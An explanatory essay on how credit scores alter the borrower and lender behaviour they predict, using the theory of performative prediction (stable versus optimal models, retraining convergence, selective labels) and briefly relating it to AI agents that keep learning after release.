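# How credit scores change the behavior they predict, and what this shows about adaptive AI agents

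## What a credit score is and who acts on it

A credit score is a number that a company computes from a person's borrowing record to rank them by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt. American department stores and finance companies began using such scores in the late 1950s, and banks later adopted them for credit cards, car loans and mortgages. The best-known score, FICO, is named after its seller, Fair Isaac Corporation. It usually runs from 300 to 850, and a higher score means a lower predicted risk.

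A credit score is a forecast of whether a person will repay a loan. Borrowers try to raise their scores, and lenders use them to approve, refuse and price loans. Both kinds of action can change whether the person repays. Machine learning researchers call this performative prediction. Decades of evidence about it from credit scoring may help in understanding AI agents that keep learning or carry memories forward after release, so that their later behavior depends partly on the effects of their earlier behavior.

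### Building a scoring model

The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes how model builders usually develop a credit score. They take the predictors from a large sample of credit records as they stood on one date, then look up the same people 18 to 24 months later to get the outcomes. People who fell 90 days or more behind in that time, or did something comparably serious such as going bankrupt, count as "bads". People who paid as agreed are "goods". Builders usually drop the cases in between, such as an account 30 or 60 days late. Bads are scarce because most people pay. An old rule of thumb is to include at least 1,500 of them, though the makers of the big commercial scores use samples of hundreds of thousands or even millions of accounts.

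The builder can compute hundreds of characteristics from the earlier snapshot, such as the number of late payments or the share of a card limit in use. Many of these carry the same information, so a typical formula uses only about eight to fifteen. The builder divides each one into ranges (card use below 50 percent, from 50 to 90, above 90) and runs a logistic regression, a statistical procedure that gives each range a weight. A person's weights add up to the predicted log-odds, the logarithm of the number of goods for every bad among people with similar records. The builder then tests the formula on part of the sample held back from the fitting and converts the log-odds into points.

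That conversion deserves a worked example, because lenders set their cutoffs in points. Suppose a score of 620 stands for odds of 8 to 1, and suppose the odds double with every 40 points. Then:

score = 620 + 40 × log₂(odds ÷ 8)

The constants are illustrative, but they produce rates close to those Fair Isaac reported at the time of the Federal Reserve's study. About 40 percent of new accounts went bad among people scoring below 520, and fewer than 1 percent among people scoring 760 or more. The formula gives 41 percent at exactly 520 and 1.1 percent at exactly 760. It gives 11.1 percent at 620 and 12.0 percent at 615, so a score five points lower near the middle of the scale means roughly nine more bad accounts per thousand borrowers.

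The match between points and odds holds only for the people and years in the builder's sample. Bhardwaj and Sengupta (2015), in *Credit Scoring and Loan Default*, stress that FICO scores rank borrowers and do not give an absolute probability of default. In any year, a borrower with a score of 620 should be more likely to default than one with 680, but the default rate at 620 can differ between 1996 and 2006. Score makers refit their models every couple of years, with no formal timetable, and usually rescale the new version to match the relation between score and risk at some chosen date. One person also has several scores at once, because the three national credit-reporting agencies (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) hold somewhat different records and Fair Isaac fits a separate formula to each.

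According to FICO, payment history makes up roughly 35 percent of a score, amounts owed 30 percent, length of credit history 15 percent, and the mix of credit types and new credit 10 percent each. The company says on its consumer site, myFICO, that these weights describe the general population and can differ for a particular person.

FICO scores do not take into account salary, employment, savings, home address, race, sex, marital status or the interest rate on any loan, although credit reports do carry address and employment details to identify the person. Someone who lost a job last week therefore has the same score as before, until a bill goes unpaid or a card balance climbs. Lenders have to ask about income separately, and how thoroughly they do so matters a good deal. Customers and lenders can also deliberately change several of the inputs. If a bank raises a customer's card limit, for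 example, the share of the limit in use falls and the score tends to rise, even if the customer does nothing.

### The four parties

Borrowers act on credit scores, and so do lenders, who mostly use them to set cutoffs and price bands. A cutoff is a score below which the lender refuses an application or reviews it much harder. A price band is a range of scores that share one interest rate. Loan officers read the bands off a rate sheet, often a grid with score ranges on one side and the size of the loan relative to the house's value on the other. Thresholds vary by lender. FICO gives the example of one lender that offers its lowest rate above 730 and another that offers it only above 760. Because lenders treat scores just above and just below a threshold differently, people near one can gain a lot from a few points. *Credit Score Doctors* (Hu, Huang and Simonov, 2020) cites a *Wall Street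 Journal* calculation from January 2015 in which going from 750 to 770 saved a borrower $13,366 in interest over the life of a 30-year, $400,000 mortgage.

Companies that buy loans also use credit scores. American banks often sell the mortgages they make. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, buy mortgages that meet their rules, guarantee them, and sell investors the right to the payments from large pools of them, a process called securitization. The bank gets its money back to lend again and no longer bears most of the risk of default. Credit scores give investors information about thousands of homeowners they could not interview themselves.

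The last group is the companies that make the scores. Fair Isaac sells FICO scores, and the three credit-reporting agencies jointly own a competitor, VantageScore. Classic FICO, an older version of the FICO score, was long the only option for mortgages sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In July 2025 the two companies' federal regulator announced that lenders would be able to use VantageScore 4.0 instead, according to Freddie Mac's *VantageScore® 4.0 Credit Model Updates* (2025).

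Mortgage lenders seldom used credit scores before 1995. In July of that year, Freddie Mac asked them to add scores to their traditional review of an applicant's history and to give people with poor scores the closest scrutiny. It launched its own automated underwriting system the same year. In American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*, the Freddie Mac executive Ann Schnare gave the company's reasons. Its research on the performance of actual mortgages had shown that generic scores were highly predictive, and a statistical system could weigh an applicant's weaknesses against their strengths better than the old checklists could. Fannie Mae also wrote to lenders, promising some patience during the transition. American Banker's *Fannie Makes a Commitment to Credit Scoring* reported that lenders had no real alternative, because Freddie Mac was already using scores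 to check the quality of the loans it bought.

By 2007, Fair Isaac estimated that its scores were used in more than three quarters of new mortgages. When each lender had its own private formula, borrowers had little to aim for. Once the two largest buyers of mortgages recommended the same kind of score, with the same guideline numbers, borrowers had a common target, and reaching it could help them buy a house.

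### A borrower at 615

Ana, an invented borrower, applies for a mortgage in 1997 with a credit score of 615. She owes $4,600 on a card with a $5,000 limit and once paid a bill 60 days late.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Qualifying for Loan Could Get Bit Easier* (1997), Freddie Mac at the time asked lenders for a particularly detailed review of applicants scoring below 620, a lighter but still full review from 620 to 660, and little more than confirmation above that. Many lenders treated 620 as a cutoff instead. Freddie Mac sent them a memo explaining that this was a misreading, and that an applicant at 610 could be acceptable if the rest of the file was strong, while one at 630 could be a bad risk.

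So on paper Ana had a fair chance, but somebody had to pay for the detailed review. Lenders told Hu and colleagues that underwriting a loan by hand took about two workdays, compared with 60 to 90 minutes using Fannie Mae's software, and the margin on a mortgage is thin. Freddie Mac's *Additional requirements for Borrowers with usable Credit Scores* (2016) later made 620 a required minimum.

Here is what each party might do about those five points:

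- Ana can pay $2,200 off her card, or she can ask the bank to raise her limit to $9,600. Either step takes her card use from 92 percent to 48 percent, and either could carry her over 620. She can also dispute an error in her record, wait for the late payment to age, go to a more expensive lender that accepts a 615, or give up on the house.
- The lender can refuse her, do the two days of work, charge her more, or keep the loan instead of selling it. It can also coach her through the five points and invite her back, since a Fair Isaac scientist has put the time needed to improve a score at as little as a month. If she comes back at 621, the lender may check her income less carefully than it would have at 615.
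- Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can move the line, replace it with fees that rise as scores fall, or spell out which strengths make up for a low score. Investors can pay less for pools full of scores just above 620.
- Fair Isaac can refit its formula once enough people have done what Ana did, and give card use less weight. A rival can offer the lender a different score, on which she might get a 640.

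Ana can lower her card ratio by paying down her debt or by raising her limit, and the formula scores both the same way. Paying down the debt plausibly makes her a safer borrower, which is improvement. Raising the limit leaves her debt unchanged, so it looks like gaming, meaning a higher score with the same risk. But a higher limit may also make her safer, because spare credit can help a household get through a bad month.

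### Performative prediction, in words

A prediction is performative when acting on it changes the data or outcomes it is about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does something instead of describing something, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020, and one of their examples was a bank using a model to decide on loans.

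The bank's model can change both a borrower's record and her repayment, as Ana's case shows. Her record changes when she adjusts her card balance or limit, so a score of 620 no longer describes quite the same mix of people as before. Now suppose a lender accepts her at 615 but charges 9 percent instead of 7 on a $150,000 loan over 30 years. Her monthly payment goes up by about $209, which makes default more likely, and the low score then looks better justified than it was. Predictions can also lead to actions that make them less accurate. Some American school districts predict which pupils will fail to graduate and then spend extra money helping them. If the help works, the forecasts turn out wrong, as the schools hoped.

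Ordinary economic change also shifts default rates, and it is easy to confuse with the effects of people acting on scores. If the largest employer in Ana's town closes, people with scores of 615 will default more often than before, but they would have done so even if Fair Isaac had never released the scores. The difference is whether the shift would have happened if nobody had acted on the prediction. After the closure, the model builder can refit the formula to the new data and be more or less done, but when the shift comes from people's responses to the score, the refitted formula causes new responses.

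We can't observe what would have happened if lenders had not used credit scores, so real figures mix performative changes, which the use of scores causes, with changes that have other causes. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) report that lenders made about 1.08 million home-purchase mortgages to people with scores of 601 to 660 in 2000 and just 293,000 in 2025, a fall of 73 percent. Lenders' use of scores must account for some of that fall, but a housing crash and a long rise in house prices also occurred in those years, so we can't tell from the fall alone how much of it was performative.

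### Older versions of the idea

Economists described this problem well before machine learning researchers did. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote about British monetary policy after 1971, when the authorities changed how they managed money and credit. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, calls the experience that followed troublesome. The money supply had moved fairly predictably with prices and economic activity, but this relationship broke down once officials tried to use it to steer the economy. He stated more generally that a pattern found in past data is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*).

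The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, as Davies's blog post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* points out. His earlier post, *goodhart as epistemologist*, shows that this version is too strong, using the example of a thermostat, which measures and targets a room's temperature without making temperature a worse measure. The trouble comes when the target is a stand-in for what people care about, as when lenders use a credit score of 620 as a stand-in for repayment.

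Robert Lucas's 1976 critique is about models used to choose policy. He argued that the equations in an economic model summarize how people behave, and that people choose their behavior based on the policies they expect, so "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". His best-known example is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Suppliers produce more when prices rise unexpectedly, because each mistakes part of the general rise for extra demand for their own product. Data from a period of steady policy will therefore show higher inflation going with higher output. But if the government permanently raises inflation to get more output, suppliers come to expect the inflation and don't produce more.

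Lucas argues in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that a model that is refitted often can forecast well over short horizons and still be useless for predicting what a new policy will do. By the same logic, a formula's accuracy in ranking borrowers before 1995 was not, by itself, evidence of how they would behave once they needed a score of 620 to get a mortgage.

Goodhart and Lucas both describe regularities that fail once people act on them. In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes a formula that became more accurate as people used it, and later less accurate. The Black–Scholes formula for pricing stock options appeared in 1973, the year an organized options exchange opened in Chicago, and at first it fitted prices there rather poorly. Traders then began carrying sheets of prices computed from the formula and buying options that looked cheap by comparison,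 and market prices moved toward the formula. After the crash of October 1987, prices moved away from it again in a consistent pattern and did not return. MacKenzie uses "Barnesian performativity" for cases where using a model makes the world more like the model, and "counterperformativity" for cases where using it makes the world less like the model.

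## The theory of performative prediction

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that nobody could publish a forecast about people and expect it to come true, because an authoritative forecast of the economy would cause activity that changed the outcome. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in 1954 by showing that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. Suppose a candidate would get 30 percent of the vote if the published forecast were 0 percent, and each extra point in the forecast adds a fifth of a point from voters who like to back a winner. A forecast of 37.5 percent then produces a vote of exactly 37.5 percent.

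In credit scoring, a lender makes a separate prediction for each applicant from a formula with a limited set of inputs, and applicants can change both their records and their repayment. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out the mathematics for this case in *Performative Prediction* (2021, first appeared in 2020).

### Stable models and optimal models

In ordinary machine learning, the builder assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution, a rule for how often each combination of record and outcome occurs. She picks the model with the lowest average loss, where loss measures how badly a prediction missed. Perdomo and colleagues replaced the fixed distribution with a distribution map, D(θ). Here θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, such as the weights in a credit score, and D(θ) is the distribution of records and outcomes that will arise if a lender deploys the model with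 those parameters. The map covers any kind of response, whether borrowers pay down cards, lenders raise rates or both.

A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ)

In this formula z is one person's record and outcome, ℓ is the loss and E is the average. The parameters θ appear twice, once in the loss and once in the source of the data, and the second appearance is what separates this from textbook statistics. A performatively optimal model is one with the lowest performative risk:

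θ(optimal) = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ)

A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data that it produces itself:

θ(stable) = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ(stable))

If a lender's model is stable, no other formula would have predicted its present borrowers better. The lender can easily check this by collecting data, refitting, and seeing whether the model changes. Finding an optimal model is hard because the lender would have to know how well each formula would predict borrowers as they would become under that formula, and its data only cover borrowers under the current model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the lender finds nothing in its data to contradict the model, though another model might do much better on the data that it would produce.

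Perdomo and colleagues mainly study retraining, which they call repeated risk minimization. The builder deploys a model θ, collects data from the resulting distribution D(θ), finds the model G(θ) that best fits those data, then deploys G(θ) and repeats the process. A model is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, meaning G(θ) = θ.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

The simplest example in the paper is a biased coin, and its numbers read easily as a loan. Let X be +1 for a borrower with a late payment on record and −1 for one without. Let Y be 1 if the borrower defaults. The chance of default is

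P(Y = 1) = 1/2 + μX + εθX

and the model's prediction is 1/2 + θX. The number μ is how much the record has to do with default in the absence of any model, and ε is how strongly the prediction feeds back into the outcome.

If μ = 0.2, then before anyone deploys a model, 70 percent of borrowers with a late payment default, compared with 30 percent of the others. These rates are unrealistically high, but they keep the arithmetic simple. Fitting a model to these data gives θ = 0.2.

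Now take ε = 0.1, as if the lender charged more to people with high predicted risk and less to people with low predicted risk. Deploying θ = 0.2 adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to the default rate of the late payers and subtracts as much from the rate of the others, so the rates become 72 and 28 percent. The builder refits and gets θ = 0.22. Every later round follows the same rule:

θ(next) = 0.2 + 0.1θ

The sequence runs 0.2, 0.22, 0.222 and converges to 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.222. At that point the model correctly predicts that about 72.2 percent of late payers will default. The multiplier 0.1 is the feedback gain, the change in the outcome after one round as a share of the change in the prediction that caused it.

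The stable model at 0.222 is perfectly calibrated and still isn't the best one. With squared error as the loss, the performative risk works out to

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

which is lowest at θ = μ ÷ (1 − 2ε) = 0.25. A lender using that model predicts 75 percent default among late payers when the true rate is 72.5 percent. Its forecasts are off by 2.5 points on average, yet its squared error is slightly smaller, because an exaggerated forecast pushes late payers' default rate further from 50 percent and makes their outcomes easier to guess. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. It is an unpleasant way to be accurate: the lender predicts better by making risky borrowers default more often. "Optimal" in this theory refers only to the size of the forecasting error.

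*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) calls a loop like this one, where ε is positive, self-fulfilling. A negative ε makes the loop self-negating, as when a school district gives extra help to pupils it forecasts will struggle, and they then do better than forecast.

A lender would be in the school district's position if it helped its riskiest borrowers, perhaps with lower payments, and gave less attention to the safe ones. With ε = −0.1, the rule becomes θ(next) = 0.2 − 0.1θ. A high prediction leads to more help and fewer defaults among late payers, so the builder refits with a lower θ. The lower prediction leads to less help and more defaults, so the next θ is higher. θ alternates above and below its resting point, getting closer each time.

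| Value of θ | ε = 0.1 | ε = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the data from before deployment | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| After one round of retraining | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| After two rounds | 0.222 | 0.182 |
| After three rounds | 0.2222 | 0.1818 |
| Stable model | 2/9 ≈ 0.2222 | 2/11 ≈ 0.1818 |
| Optimal model | 0.25 | 0.1667 |

When ε = −0.1, the most accurate lender predicts that 66.7 percent of late payers will default, but the true rate is 68.3 percent. Because it understates the risk, it also gives them less help.

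### When retraining settles

The coin settles because its feedback gain is small. To extend the result to models with many parameters, Perdomo and colleagues used the earth mover's distance, W₁, to measure how far a whole distribution moves. It treats two distributions as piles of earth and finds the least total work needed to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by the distance it travels. If every borrower cuts card use by three percentage points and nothing else changes, the distance is three points. If only one borrower in ten does so, it is 0.3 points.

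A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

where the double bars mean ordinary straight-line distance between parameters. This ε is a size and can't be negative, so the two versions of the coin both have a sensitivity of 0.1.

The theorem also needs two conditions on the loss, which concern its slope, ∇ℓ, as θ changes. The loss is β-jointly smooth if the slope never changes abruptly, either when the data point moves or when the parameters do:

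‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖ and ‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z; θ′)‖ ≤ β‖θ − θ′‖

It is γ-strongly convex if it curves upward everywhere by at least a set amount, like a bowl with a definite bottom:

ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′)·(θ − θ′) + (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖²

For the coin, β and γ both equal 2. Perdomo and colleagues proved that if the loss meets both conditions and the distribution map is ε-sensitive, then for any two models

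‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖

and if ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a unique performatively stable model. After t rounds, the distance to that model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵗ times the starting distance.

The proof is short enough to sketch. Deploy two models, θ and θ′, and refit each one to its own data.

1. On the data from θ′, the average slope of the loss at G(θ′) is zero, because G(θ′) is the bottom of that bowl. (If the bottom lies at the edge of the allowed range, the argument needs a small adjustment.)
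2. Swap in the data from θ. They differ from the old data by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, and the slope changes by at most β for each unit that the data move. The slope at G(θ′) is now at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖.
3. The bottom of the new bowl is G(θ). By strong convexity, the slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the bottom, so G(θ′) can be at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖ ÷ γ away from it.

So refitting brings any two models closer together by a fixed factor whenever εβ/γ is below one. Such a rule is a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem shows that repeating a contraction leads to the same resting point from any starting point. In the coin example, εβ/γ is 0.1, which equals the gain in the retraining rule.

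Cutting the distance to a thousandth of its starting value takes three rounds when the factor is 0.1, ten when it is 0.5 and 66 when it is 0.9. Score makers refit every couple of years, so a loop with a factor of 0.9 would settle in principle, but getting that close would take more than a century.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions goes:

- Without strong convexity, let the loss be βyθ with θ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome y be ε times the deployed θ. This loss is a straight line in θ, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range. Retraining jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is.
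- Without smoothness, a loss with a sharp kink can make retraining jump between 2 and −1/(2ε). At ε = 0.1 that means 2 and −5. A weaker response makes the swing wider.
- With too strong a response, take squared error and an outcome of 1 + εθ, so that θ(next) = 1 + εθ. At ε = 1 the parameter grows by one each round and no stable model exists. At ε = 2, starting from 0, it goes 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, although a stable model exists at −1.

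One line of algebra is enough to find the stable model in the last example, but with many parameters the problem can be intractable. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that once εβ/γ is even slightly above one, finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem for which computer scientists expect no fast method. So when retraining fails to find a stable model, there may be no other fast method that would succeed.

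### Cutoffs

The theory fits lenders' use of cutoffs such as 620 poorly, because ε-sensitivity rules out sudden jumps. In Perdomo and colleagues' example of a jump, a model predicts a single number θ between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if θ is at least 1/2 and 1 if θ is lower. A builder who deploys 0 sees the outcome 1 and refits to 1, then sees 0 and refits to 0, and so on forever, because no stable model exists. The models 0 and 1 are also the two worst, each with a squared error of 1, while θ = 1/2 has an error of 1/4.

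Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the assumption of weak and smooth responses "patently false in practice" because so many decisions rest on thresholds. Their companion paper, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, where pupils' actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff for extra help. They propose that the institution choose at random among several models, because some such mixture is stable however people respond.

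But an abrupt change for individuals need not mean an abrupt change for the whole population. Suppose one applicant in 500 scores exactly 620, and a lender moves its cutoff from 620 to 621. That applicant is treated very differently and the other 499 are treated as before, so the lender's overall data change only a little. The example with no stable model is different because every outcome in it depends on the same number crossing 1/2. A lender with a cutoff and a wide spread of applicants could still fit the theorem, with an ε that depends on how many people score near the cutoff. If borrowers cluster just above 620, ε rises, and small changes to the formula can change the data much more. Researchers can check for this clustering in credit data.

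### Settling on the worst model

Retraining may converge to a bad model, but Perdomo and colleagues proved a limit on how far that model can be from an optimal one. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit that the data move, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. For the coin with ε = 0.1 and θ between 0 and 1, that limit is 0.2, and the actual distance is 0.028.

In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) showed that the limit can be too loose to be informative. In their example the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ², and the data point z always equals ε times the deployed θ. We can think of θ as the effort, from 0 to 1, that a lender puts into marketing a loan, and z as the demand for that loan. The lender's profit, the loss with its sign reversed, is then effort times demand minus a cost that grows with the square of the effort.

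Let β and γ be 1 and ε be 0.8, so that demand is always 0.8 times effort. The lender starts at full effort, sees demand of 0.8 and earns 0.30. Its analysts calculate that cutting effort to 0.8 would raise profit to 0.32 if demand stayed at 0.8. After the cut, however, demand falls to 0.64 and profit to 0.192. The analysts then recommend cutting effort to 0.64, which lowers profit to 0.123. Each further cut looks profitable in the lender's own data but lowers profit once demand responds, so effort and profit both shrink toward zero. Zero effort is the only stable choice, and it is also the least profitable.

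The general formula shows when this happens. The performative risk in the example is

PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ²

so the stable model at zero has the highest risk of all whenever ε is above γ/(2β). Retraining converges whenever ε is below γ/β. Between those two values, retraining dependably leads to the worst model, and the gap between it and the best model grows without limit as the range of allowed parameters widens. Below γ/(2β), the same stable model is the best one.

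The example is too contrived to forecast what lenders do, but it shows that a score can stop changing without being a good one. To find a better model, the lender needs some knowledge of how people would respond to models it has not deployed, so it has to experiment or estimate the distribution map. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves a related result, that social events can always be predicted accurately, however people respond to the predictions, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. The coin at its resting point is a mild case, since its 72.2 percent forecast for late payers is exactly right, but 70 percent of them would have defaulted without the model.

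### Missing outcomes, outside causes and memory

The theorem also makes several assumptions that don't hold for lenders, including that they observe every outcome. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every applicant would repay but the model approves only a tenth of them. Refitting on the approved tenth pushes the model's parameter to one end of its allowed range, while refitting on everybody would push it to the opposite end. Nobody in the example reacts to the model, so missing outcomes can push retraining in the wrong direction even without any performative effect.

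Outside events also change the data. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) write the data in period t as a mixture, (1 − α)D(θ) + αP, where P changes for reasons unrelated to the model and α is its share. They found that the outside share weakens the feedback loop by reducing the contraction factor to (1 − α)εβ/γ. Changes in P also move the stable model, so retraining has to track it over time. Retraining does this well when P changes slowly and poorly when P changes abruptly.

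In the original theory, deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution of data. But people may take years to work out how a lending model operates and adjust to it. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) therefore replaces the distribution map with a transition map, in which the new data depend on both the deployed model and the previous data.

In a slower version of the coin example, the same model produces different data in different years. Suppose that ε = 0.1 but only half of the remaining response happens each year. In the first year after the lender deploys θ = 0.2, the late payers' default rate rises from 70 to 71 percent. If the lender keeps the same model for a second year, the rate reaches 71.5 percent, and it would keep rising toward 72. A researcher who looked only at the first year would estimate the feedback gain at 0.05, half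 its true value.

### Five claims that credit data could contradict

Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a distribution map in the real world. Recording one would require releasing many models and logging how the population changed after each, which would be slow and expensive and might be unethical. American credit scoring is a poor substitute because it has had few score versions, spread over decades that also included a housing crash. Still, the theory's assumptions and results imply what the credit scoring record should look like.

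1. Deploying a model shifts the data. This would be wrong for credit scores if borrowers' records and repayment after lenders adopted them looked just as they would have looked anyway. The sensitivity ε would then be close to zero, and ordinary statistics would be enough. The most useful evidence will come from similar people whom lenders treated differently because of a score.

2. Similar models produce similar data. A small revision to a formula, or a change of a few points in a cutoff, should have small effects on who borrows and who defaults. Large effects from small changes would count against the claim, and so would heavy crowding of borrowers just above a line.

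3. Retraining settles when responses are weak. If studies found weak responses to scores, yet each new version of a score had to change as much as the one before because of how people had reacted to it, the theorem would be a bad guide to credit. Missing outcomes for refused applicants could produce the same pattern, as could changes in the wider economy.

4. A settled model can be a poor one. No data can refute a bare possibility. But if lenders who tried other scores, or other ways of using the same score, kept finding that they did no better, the possibility would matter little in practice.

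5. The same model always produces the same data, whatever came before. Classic FICO makes a good test, because mortgage lenders used it for so long. If the default rate at a given score moved as borrowers and lenders learned how to use the score, and outside events did not account for the movement, this claim would be false and the version of the theory with memory would fit better.

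## What it means for a score to stay accurate

The default rate at a given credit score changes over time, sometimes by a lot. Whether that makes the score less accurate depends on the meaning of "accurate," which people in the credit business use for two different properties.

Ranking accuracy is how well a score puts people who will default below people who will not. Calibration is whether a given score corresponds to the same default rate as it did when the builder fitted the model. A score can have either one without the other. Suppose 6 percent of borrowers default, and a company gives all of them the same score, labeled as a 6 percent risk. The score is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a lender choose between two applicants. Suppose another company adds 100 points to everyone's score. The order of borrowers stays the same, but a lender that still approves people at 620 will accept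 applicants it would have refused before the change.

### Measuring the ranking

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) statistic is a common measure of ranking accuracy. It compares the percentage of defaulters who score below a given cutoff with the percentage of non-defaulters who do. K-S is the largest gap between the two percentages at any cutoff. It is 0 if both groups have the same distribution of scores and 100 if every defaulter scores below every non-defaulter.

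The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a lower score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, with a tie counting as half. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Credit analysts often quote the Gini coefficient instead, which is 2 × AUC − 1.

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 borrowers in each of five score bands. The default rate in every band doubles from the first year to the second.

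| Score band | Defaults in year one | Defaults in year two |
|---|---|---|
| Below 580 | 160 (16%) | 320 (32%) |
| 580–619 | 80 (8%) | 160 (16%) |
| 620–659 | 40 (4%) | 80 (8%) |
| 660–699 | 20 (2%) | 40 (4%) |
| 700 and above | 10 (1%) | 20 (2%) |
| K-S statistic | 39.9 | 42.7 |
| AUC | 0.748 | 0.765 |

In both years, every band has a lower default rate than the one below it. In the first year, 240 of the 310 defaulters (77.4 percent) score below 620, compared with 1,760 of the 4,690 non-defaulters (37.5 percent). The gap of 39.9 points is the K-S statistic. In the second year, the defaulters are spread across the bands in the same proportions, but a smaller share of the remaining non-defaulters are in the low bands, so the gap widens. The score has become slightly better at ranking by both measures, but a lender that relied on it has lost twice as many loans.

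To keep the default rate in every band it accepts at or below 4 percent, the lender could set its cutoff at 620 in the first year but would need 660 in the second. Score makers promise a ranking, which isn't enough to set a cutoff. A lender that keeps 620 for years is relying on calibration. FICO advises lenders to track default rates at each score and adjust their cutoffs, and notes that American bank regulators expect lenders to validate their models every year.

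K-S can also stay the same when a score ranks some people in the wrong order. Suppose the first-year default rates in the two bands between 620 and 699 were swapped, so that people at 680 were riskier than people at 640. K-S would still be 39.9, because the largest gap is at 620 and the swap wouldn't change it. The AUC would fall only from 0.748 to 0.734. So a steady K-S is good evidence that a score still separates very risky people from very safe ones, but weaker evidence that it correctly ranks people forty points apart.

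### Loans that nobody made

Lenders cannot see whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. These missing outcomes can mislead retraining, and they also distort measured accuracy. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem because earlier decisions determine which outcomes are visible.

Suppose the invented lender refuses everyone below 620 in the first year. It then observes 70 defaults on 3,000 loans. On those loans, the K-S statistic is 24.4 instead of 39.9, and the AUC is 0.646 instead of 0.748. The score and the applicants are the same, but the lender has removed the riskiest people, who were the easiest to tell apart from the rest. A lender that uses a score more strictly will therefore see it perform worse in its own records.

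Borrowers with lower scores can even appear safer than those with higher scores. Say the lender does the two days of work on applicants between 580 and 619 and approves the 100 strongest, people with large savings and steady jobs. Three of them default. Its records now show a 3 percent default rate below 620 and 4 percent just above. An analyst who assumed those rates applied to all applicants in each band would lower the cutoff, and the next 100 people approved from the lower band would default much more often than the first.

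For American mortgages, much of the repayment record is missing. McBride (2026) notes in *Q3 NY Fed Report* that lenders have recently made almost no mortgages to people with scores below 620 and few to people below 660, so nobody can directly observe how a typical borrower with a score of 600 would handle a mortgage today. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, followed people whose credit records showed a mortgage inquiry from a lender. After adjusting for age and place, they found that about 3 percent of those with scores from 500 to 600 took out a mortgage in the same quarter or the next, compared with 9 percent of those with scores from 661 to 780. Some of the rest were only shopping around, but many were surely turned down.

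General credit scores can avoid part of this problem because they predict serious lateness on any debt. If mortgage lenders refuse someone, her credit card record can still show whether she falls seriously behind. But it doesn't show how she would have handled a mortgage, and people with no usable credit record provide no data at all. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has estimated that 11 percent of American consumers have no score. Measured accuracy therefore always depends on both the score and the lending decisions of its time.

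### The record before the pandemic

In the late 2010s, Bloomberg reported that a decade of economic growth had artificially inflated credit scores. FICO replied that average scores had risen because people had fewer blemishes on their records and more unused credit. It also said that the K-S statistic of FICO Score 8 had been very stable for more than six years and was slightly higher than ten years earlier. FICO was defending its own product with its own data, and a K-S for the whole population would be slow to reflect trouble around 620. In the same post, FICO conceded that calibration, the relation between score and repayment, can shift, and that the risk at a given score had risen for credit cards over the previous several years.

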